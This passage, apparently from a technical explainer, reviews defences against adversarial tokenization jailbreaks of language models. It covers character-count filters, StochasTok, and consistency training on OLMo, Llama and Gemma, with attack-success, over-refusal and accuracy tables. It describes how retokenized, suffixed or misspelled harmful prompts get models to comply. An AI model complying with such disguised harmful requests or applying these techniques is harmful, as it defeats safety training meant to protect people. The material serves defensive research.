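The filter doesn't react until the number of tokens rises by 54% to 67%, depending on the tokenizer. Moving a boundary without adding a token doesn't change the average. Yet a single split can sometimes change a model's predictions sharply, as Wolf and colleagues found with "river".

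*Broken-Token* also applies the filter to a sliding window, to find encoded passages inside normal text. In a five-token window, one split token lowers the average only to about 3.6, because the window still covers four ordinary tokens' worth of text. Two split tokens lower it to about 2.7, close to the thresholds. A filter sensitive enough to catch a single split would produce many false alarms on short words and punctuation.

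Some ordinary text also has few characters per token. The filter has trouble distinguishing encoded English from normal Chinese or Arabic, so *Broken-Token* adds a second tokenizer to identify the script. Qwen's tokenizer makes every digit a separate token, so a harmless table of figures could also fall below the threshold.

A canonicality check on the same token IDs works for retokenized prompts in any language and at any depth, so there is little reason to use the filter on them. Character counts remain useful for the ciphers they were designed to detect.

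### Why these defences don't cover open weights

Re-encoding, input restrictions and canonicality checks are part of the software around the model. A company that serves an open-weight model can apply them to its customers' inputs, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model with different software and give it any token IDs. They can also leave out separate guard models and probes. For downloaded models, a defence against retokenized prompts has to be in the weights, and even then the user can remove it with further training.

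## Training models to respond alike to every tokenization

A defence that remains in place when a model's weights are shared has to change how the model responds to retokenized prompts. Wolf and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B to respond to retokenized prompts as it already responds to the canonical ones, and the success rate of adversarial tokenizations on harmful prompts fell from 40% to about 2%. The training made the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary tasks and did not reliably protect it from attacks that change the text.

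### From translation to robustness

Training on varied tokenizations comes from machine translation. Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, split each sentence differently each time it came up in training, to teach the system how words are built and make it less sensitive to odd splits. For most language pairs, this added one to two points of BLEU, a 100-point score for overlap with human translations. The gains were larger on kinds of text missing from the training data. On German patents translated into English, for example, the score rose from 22.7 to 32.7.

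Kudo had to use a different kind of tokenizer because byte-pair encoding gives only one split per text. In *BPE-Dropout*, Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019) made byte-pair encoding produce different splits by skipping each merge with a small probability, usually 10%, during training, and used the ordinary tokenizer afterwards. This improved translation by up to 2.3 points. They also compared varying the splits of the source sentence, the translation, or both. Varying both worked best with 250,000 sentence pairs. With 16 million, varying both lowered the score from 34.4 to 33.7, while varying only the source raised it to 34.8.

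Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025) brought the idea to language models in *StochasTok*. Their method starts from the canonical tokens, splits a random one into two smaller tokens and repeats, by default making about one split for every ten tokens. They wanted models to learn spelling and did not study safety. A 50-million-parameter model pretrained this way later learned word games, such as finding the word with the most "e"s, almost perfectly, while an ordinarily pretrained model struggled. In a test of addition, a model trained with StochasTok was nearly perfect on four tokenizations of the questions, including three not used in its training. A model trained only on single characters scored close to zero on the three that were not character-level.

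Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, tested whether such training also helps against adversarial tokenizations. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the same word games. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered 94.0% of questions correctly when they were tokenized canonically, but its accuracy fell by 29.8 points on random tokenizations and to 6.1% on adversarial ones. StochasTok at its default rate reduced the drop on random tokenizations to 11.7 points, and at five times that rate to 0.5 points, with no loss of accuracy on canonical questions.

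StochasTok can't produce every tokenization because it only splits tokens in two. To turn `revolution` into `re`, `vol`, `ution`, it would first have to produce `revol` or `volution`, and neither is in the vocabulary. Steger and colleagues therefore also sampled uniformly from all tokenizations with a given number of extra tokens. The model trained on these scored 69.6% under adversarial tokenization, compared with 6.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. A follow-up test suggests that the wider range of tokenizations matters more than the uniform sampling.

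Some of the benefit doesn't require training. Steger and colleagues put five solved examples in Llama-3.1-8B's prompt and tested it under adversarial tokenization. Its accuracy was 18.8% when the examples were tokenized canonically and about 50% when they were retokenized. But the test used multiple-choice questions about letters in words, and a model could become robust on those without getting better at refusing harmful requests.

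The main drawback appears in pretraining. Sims and colleagues found no loss on standard benchmarks at their default rate. Steger and colleagues tested a rate of one split for every two tokens, which raised a small model's perplexity on canonical text from 29.8 to 53.1 and lowered its accuracy on four benchmarks by 1.8 to 5 points. It also reduced the model's perplexity on retokenized text from 474.7 to 30.3.

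### Why the predicted text should stay canonical

Wolf and colleagues explain this cost with two propositions, one about varying the text a model predicts and one about varying only the prompt.

Suppose the training program turns a text x into the tokenization t with probability q(t | x). The model's probability for t is P(x), its total probability for the text, multiplied by P(t | x), the share that belongs to this tokenization. The training loss for t is therefore

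−log P(t) = −log P(x) − log P(t | x).

Averaging the last term over the tokenizations that the program draws gives H(q) + KL(q ‖ P), where

- H(q) = −Σ q(t | x) log q(t | x) is the entropy of the tokenizer, a measure of how unpredictable its choice is;
- KL(q ‖ P) = Σ q(t | x) log [q(t | x) / P(t | x)] measures how far the model's shares are from the tokenizer's. It is zero if they match and positive otherwise.

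The average loss is then

average of −log P(t) = average of −log P(x) + average of H(q) + average of KL(q ‖ P).

The model can reduce the KL term to zero, but only by reproducing the tokenizer's random choices in its own output. It can't reduce H(q). In the small vocabulary from the first section, `_cat` has six tokenizations. If the tokenizer picks among them evenly, the loss is at least the loss for the text itself plus ln 6, or 1.79 nats. If it picks the canonical one 90% of the time and each of the others 2% of the time, the minimum extra loss is still 0.49 nats.

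This extra loss doesn't mean that the model predicts text badly. The probability of a text, P(x), is the sum over all its tokenizations, but the usual scores count only the canonical one, which now has a smaller share of that probability. Steger and colleagues measured a rise in perplexity equivalent to 0.58 nats per token, as if each canonical token had become 44% less likely. Some of that rise could also come from poorer predictions of the text.

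The second proposition covers the case where only the prompt varies. Let z be the prompt's text, t_z a random tokenization of it, x the continuation and c(x) the continuation's canonical tokens. If the loss counts only the continuation, then

average of −log P(c(x) | t_z) = H(x | z) + average of KL(true ‖ P) + average of −log P(c(x) | x, t_z).

H(x | z) is the uncertainty about what comes next given the prompt, and no training can remove it. The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities for continuations are from the true ones, and the last term is the loss from any probability the model gives to non-canonical tokenizations of the continuation. Both terms are zero for a perfect model, so its loss is H(x | z), as in ordinary training.

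This formula omits the tokenizer's entropy because the program chooses t_z from the prompt alone. The right continuation of "The capital of France is" is the same however the program splits it. Ordinary training doesn't cover a prompt's other tokenizations. Varying the prompt's tokenization trains the model on them without requiring it to predict anything random.

The propositions describe the best possible model. They don't guarantee anything about a real model, which can lose accuracy on other tasks for many reasons after brief fine-tuning. They are consistent with the translation results on large datasets, where varying the tokenization of the source text helped, but varying the tokenization of the translation as well did harm.

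### How consistency training works

James Chua and colleagues introduced consistency training in 2024 to stop irrelevant cues, such as hints about the answer a user would like to hear, from biasing a model's reasoning. They trained the model to respond the same way with and without the cue. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) applied the method to jailbreaks and added a version that compares internal activations. Wolf and colleagues applied the idea to tokenization, where the two prompts contain exactly the same text. Their procedure is as follows:

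1. Make two copies of the model. One, the reference, stays frozen. The other, the student, is the one to train.
2. Give the reference a prompt in canonical tokens and record its behaviour. Some versions of the method also sample a reply of up to 128 tokens from it.
3. Draw eight random tokenizations of the user's request, leaving the chat markers as they are. On average, these have 3.62 times as many tokens as the canonical one.
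4. Give the student all nine tokenizations, each followed by the reference's reply if there is one, and measure how far its behaviour on each is from the reference's behaviour on the canonical prompt.
5. Update the student to reduce the difference on the canonical prompt and on the two retokenized prompts where it was largest.

The loss is (d₀ + d₁ + d₂) / 3, where d₀ is the difference on the canonical prompt and d₁ and d₂ are the two largest of the other eight differences. Including d₀ discourages changes to the student's behaviour on ordinary prompts.

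The researchers measured the differences in two main ways. Output matching compares the next-token probabilities at each position of the reply, using

d = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / s(v)],

where p(v) is the reference's probability for token v, s(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the reference starts a refusal with probability 0.9 and an answer with probability 0.1, while the student gives each 0.5. The difference at that position is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. It falls to zero when the student also gives 0.9 and 0.1.

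Activation matching compares hidden states instead. If h is the reference's hidden state and g is the student's, the difference is ‖g − h‖² / ‖h‖², averaged over the layers. The main version compares hidden states only at the last token of the prompt, so it needs no reply.

Neither method needs anyone to label prompts as harmful or write example answers. But this also means that if the reference model answers a harmful request written in canonical tokens, the student learns to answer it in every tokenization.

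### Results on harmful prompts

Wolf and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B for 700 steps on a mixture of harmful prompts and ordinary instructions, with harmful prompts making up a little over a quarter. They then tested it on 200 held-out harmful prompts. They searched again for adversarial tokenizations against each trained model, which is a harder test than reusing the ones that had worked on the original model.

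The table gives the share of prompts on which the attack succeeded when the model always wrote its most likely token. The last column gives the share of 250 safe prompts from XSTest that the model refused. These prompts are written to look like harmful requests.

| Training | Attack success | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| Reference's replies, canonical prompts only | 32.5% | 10.2% |
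| StochasTok, lighter setting | 20.5% | 10.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on retokenized prompts | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| Output matching | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Output matching, using only the sampled tokens | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| Activation matching | 3.8% | 6.4% |

Consistency training cut the number of successful attacks from 80 to between four and eight. The differences between its three versions are too small to rank them. Activation matching alone gave rates between 1% and 8% across training runs with different random seeds. The order of the canonical-only and StochasTok models is also uncertain, since it reversed under a second judge. Under both judges, every trained model in this comparison was harder to attack than the original.

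StochasTok can give similar protection at heavier settings. At the heaviest setting, the attack succeeded on 4.5% of prompts, but 42% of the tokens the model wrote were non-canonical. After training that varied only the prompt, that share was under 0.1%.

Supervised fine-tuning used the same nine tokenizations of each prompt, but paired them with fixed responses: answers from a public dataset for the ordinary instructions, and refusals sampled from the reference model for the harmful prompts. It stopped the attack just as well. Its high refusal rate on safe prompts may be partly due to chance, since two further training runs refused 9.2% and 11.0%, bringing the average over the three to about 15%. The stronger argument against it is that it lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 12.8 points, compared with 3.3 for output matching. Wolf and colleagues suggest that training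 on the dataset's answers changes the model's own way of responding, whereas consistency training uses replies that the model would already give.

### What the training needs

To be effective, the training has to use tokenizations far from the canonical one. When Wolf and colleagues used output matching with lighter splitting, which increased the token count by only 28%, the attack still succeeded on 16.5% of prompts. With StochasTok at a similar depth, it succeeded on 20.5%. Also varying the predicted text during training therefore makes little difference to the attack at this depth.

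The training also has to include harmful prompts. Training on harmless prompts alone reduced attack success only to 31.5%. It partly carried over to harmful prompts, removing about three quarters of the distance between the final hidden states for their retokenized and canonical versions, but the remaining quarter was evidently enough to prevent many refusals. Adding harmful prompts to the training removed nearly all of the distance.

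Training on harmful prompts alone causes the opposite problem. The model refused too many harmless requests, including 46.5% of ordinary instructions and 61.4% of the safe XSTest prompts. In mixed training data, the exact share of harmful prompts seems less important, since 10%, 29% and 50% gave similar protection against adversarial tokenization.

More tokenizations of the same prompts can't replace new prompts, at least for output matching. With Llama-3.2-3B, the researchers kept only an eighth of the prompts and drew eight times as many tokenizations of each. Attack success, measured with randomly sampled replies, rose from 2.2% with the full set to 20.6%, and the drop in GSM8K score grew from 7.5 to 25.9 points. Using the usual eight tokenizations of each remaining prompt was better, with 6.0% attack success and a drop of 15.9 points. A form of activation matching that also covers the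 reply stayed at 1.3% attack success even with an eighth of the prompts. Each result comes from a single training run.

Focusing on the two worst tokenizations made no measurable difference to robustness, but it saved computation because the program computed updates for three tokenizations of each prompt instead of nine.

It is unclear how well the protection carries over to other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi found that fine-tuning on several tokenizations of English text made models more robust in other languages, but they measured accuracy on ordinary tasks. When Wolf and colleagues applied two versions of that method to their own prompt mixture, adversarial tokenizations succeeded on 20.0% and 12.0% of the harmful prompts, compared with 49.0% for a model trained the same way on canonically tokenized copies.

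### The refusal probe recovers

Before training, the frozen refusal probe detected only 31.7% of harmful prompts in adversarial tokenizations. On the models whose training included harmful prompts, the same probe, with its original weights, detected between 79% and 98%. Training on harmless prompts alone barely helped:

| Training | Harmful prompts detected under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 31.7% |
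| Output matching, harmless prompts only | 33.3% |
| Output matching, using only the sampled tokens | 79.4% |
| Output matching | 92.1% |
| Activation matching | 98.4% |

Activation matching's 98.4% is the least surprising result, because the method trains the hidden state that the probe reads to stay close to the reference's. Output matching never compares hidden states, so its 92.1% is better evidence that repairing the behaviour also restores the signal, and in the same direction as before. A developer who already uses such a probe might therefore be able to keep it after consistency training, but would still need to check, because the test covers one model and 63 prompts.

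### Spelling noise and other attacks

The protection extends to random misspellings, which the training didn't include. When each harmful prompt had eight random character substitutions, the original model's rate of unsafe replies was 19.5%. Output matching reduced the rate to zero and activation matching reduced it to 1.0%, but output matching on harmless prompts alone raised it to 26.5%. The output-matched model refused misspelled ordinary instructions no more often than the original model did, and misspelled XSTest prompts only 6.4 points more often, so its improvement did not come from refusing everything that looked odd.

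Transfer to deliberate attacks on the text was much less consistent. Wolf and colleagues tested two such attacks, one that adds a string to the end of the prompt and one that substitutes chosen characters, on OLMo-2-7B and two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. Consistency training had also worked well against adversarial tokenization on the smaller models, reducing its success rate from 32.0% to at most 1.5% on Llama-3.2-3B and from 38.5% to at most 9.5% on Gemma-3-4B. The table shows how often the two text attacks succeeded.

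| Attack and model | No training | Output matching | Activation matching, end of prompt | Activation matching, prompt and reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added string, Llama | 41.0% | 22.5% | 17.0% | 29.5% |
| Added string, Gemma | 46.5% | 73.5% | 24.5% | 76.0% |
| Added string, OLMo | 65.5% | 81.6% | 45.5% | 74.5% |
| Changed characters, Llama | 48.0% | 17.0% | 36.5% | 18.0% |
| Changed characters, Gemma | 8.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% | 2.5% |
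| Changed characters, OLMo | 50.0% | 41.6% | 46.7% | 36.5% |

On Gemma and OLMo, output matching made the added-string attack considerably more effective. A developer who tested only adversarial tokenization would have missed this and released a model more vulnerable to that attack.

Only activation matching at the end of the prompt reduced the added string's success on all three models. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* found the reverse for its irrelevant cues, with output-based training defending better against jailbreaks. Wolf and colleagues suggest that matching hidden states makes more sense for retokenized prompts because the two versions are the same text.

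The Gemma result is weaker than it looks, though, because 41% of that model's replies under the added-string attack were degenerate, for example a single repeated token. Such replies are safer than compliance, but a model that gives them hasn't learned to refuse. The researchers didn't count them as successful attacks because they contain nothing harmful. Without that rule, the attack success rate would be 64.0% instead of 24.5%.

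Consistency training helps when an attacker combines retokenization with another method. On the original OLMo-2-7B, a set of jailbreak prompts succeeded 12% of the time with canonical tokenization and 68% of the time with adversarial tokenization. After consistency training that matched activations at the end of the prompt, the rates fell to 6.3% and 12.0%, respectively.

### The loss of accuracy

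Every version of the training reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks. The table gives the change in percentage points on MMLU (knowledge questions), GSM8K and IFEval (following precise instructions).

| Model and training | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, canonical prompts only | −2.0 | −4.2 | −6.7 |
| OLMo, supervised fine-tuning | −5.8 | −12.8 | −18.5 |
| OLMo, output matching | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
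| OLMo, activation matching, end of prompt | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |
| Llama, output matching | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
| Llama, activation matching, end of prompt | −29.3 | −2.4 | −18.9 |
| Llama, activation matching, prompt and reply | −0.5 | −2.4 | −13.3 |
| Gemma, output matching | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |
| Gemma, activation matching, end of prompt | −9.5 | −54.1 | −44.0 |
| Gemma, activation matching, prompt and reply | −1.1 | −7.7 | −13.7 |

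On OLMo, output matching reduced performance about as much as the same kind of training on canonical prompts alone. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from fine-tuning itself, and little from the retokenized prompts.

Performance fell more on the two smaller models. Activation matching at the end of the prompt, which transferred best to other attacks, left Llama close to chance on MMLU and cut Gemma's GSM8K score from 74.5% to 20.4%. Extending the matching to the reply avoided most of this damage but made the added string more effective on Gemma. No version was best on every measure, and a loss of 13 points or more on IFEval would be hard to justify when a hosted service can get the same defence, with almost no downside, by re-encoding its input.

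The method can probably be improved. On Llama, output matching scored 47.7% on IFEval with the standard loss and 55.3% when the researchers spread the weight more smoothly over the eight tokenizations. They haven't tested whether the protection survives later fine-tuning for another purpose. It may not, because ordinary fine-tuning on harmless instructions raised attack success on the original OLMo-2-7B from 40% to 50%.

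### Models that read bytes

A more radical remedy is to use a byte-level model, which has one ID for each of the 256 possible bytes, plus a few special markers. No ID stands for a longer fragment, so the recursion from the first section gives exactly one way to tokenize any text.

This removes the problem at its source, even when someone runs the model with their own software. Each text has only one possible token sequence, so there are no retokenized prompts or non-canonical outputs, and the probability of the sequence is the probability of the text. A prompt also can't end in the middle of a multi-letter token. Re-encoding a stored transcript gives the sequence that the model originally read or wrote, unless other software has changed the text.

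Using bytes instead of tokens makes inputs longer. At 4.5 characters per token, an English prompt of 1,000 tokens becomes 4,500 bytes, and a standard attention step, which compares every position with every earlier one, needs about 20 times as many comparisons. Models that group bytes into larger units internally can avoid much of this increase. A fixed rule should determine the grouping from the bytes, because a user who could choose the grouping would again have many ways to present the same text.

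Word bans would become simpler but would still need a program that tracks the text, because blocking a single byte would block a letter everywhere. Synonyms, paraphrases and misspellings would get past the bans, as they do now.

Text that looks the same on screen can be encoded as different byte sequences. For example, "é" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent character. Software can convert such variants to a standard form before the model reads them, but someone who runs the model themselves can skip that step.

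A byte-level model could still understand a harmful request in unusual text but fail to refuse it. Misspellings, ciphers and added strings all change the bytes, so they would still be unfamiliar input, as they are for today's models. A byte-level model might cope better with misspellings, because changing one letter alters only one ID and doesn't change how the surrounding text is split into tokens. Its developers would still have to train and test its refusals on altered text.
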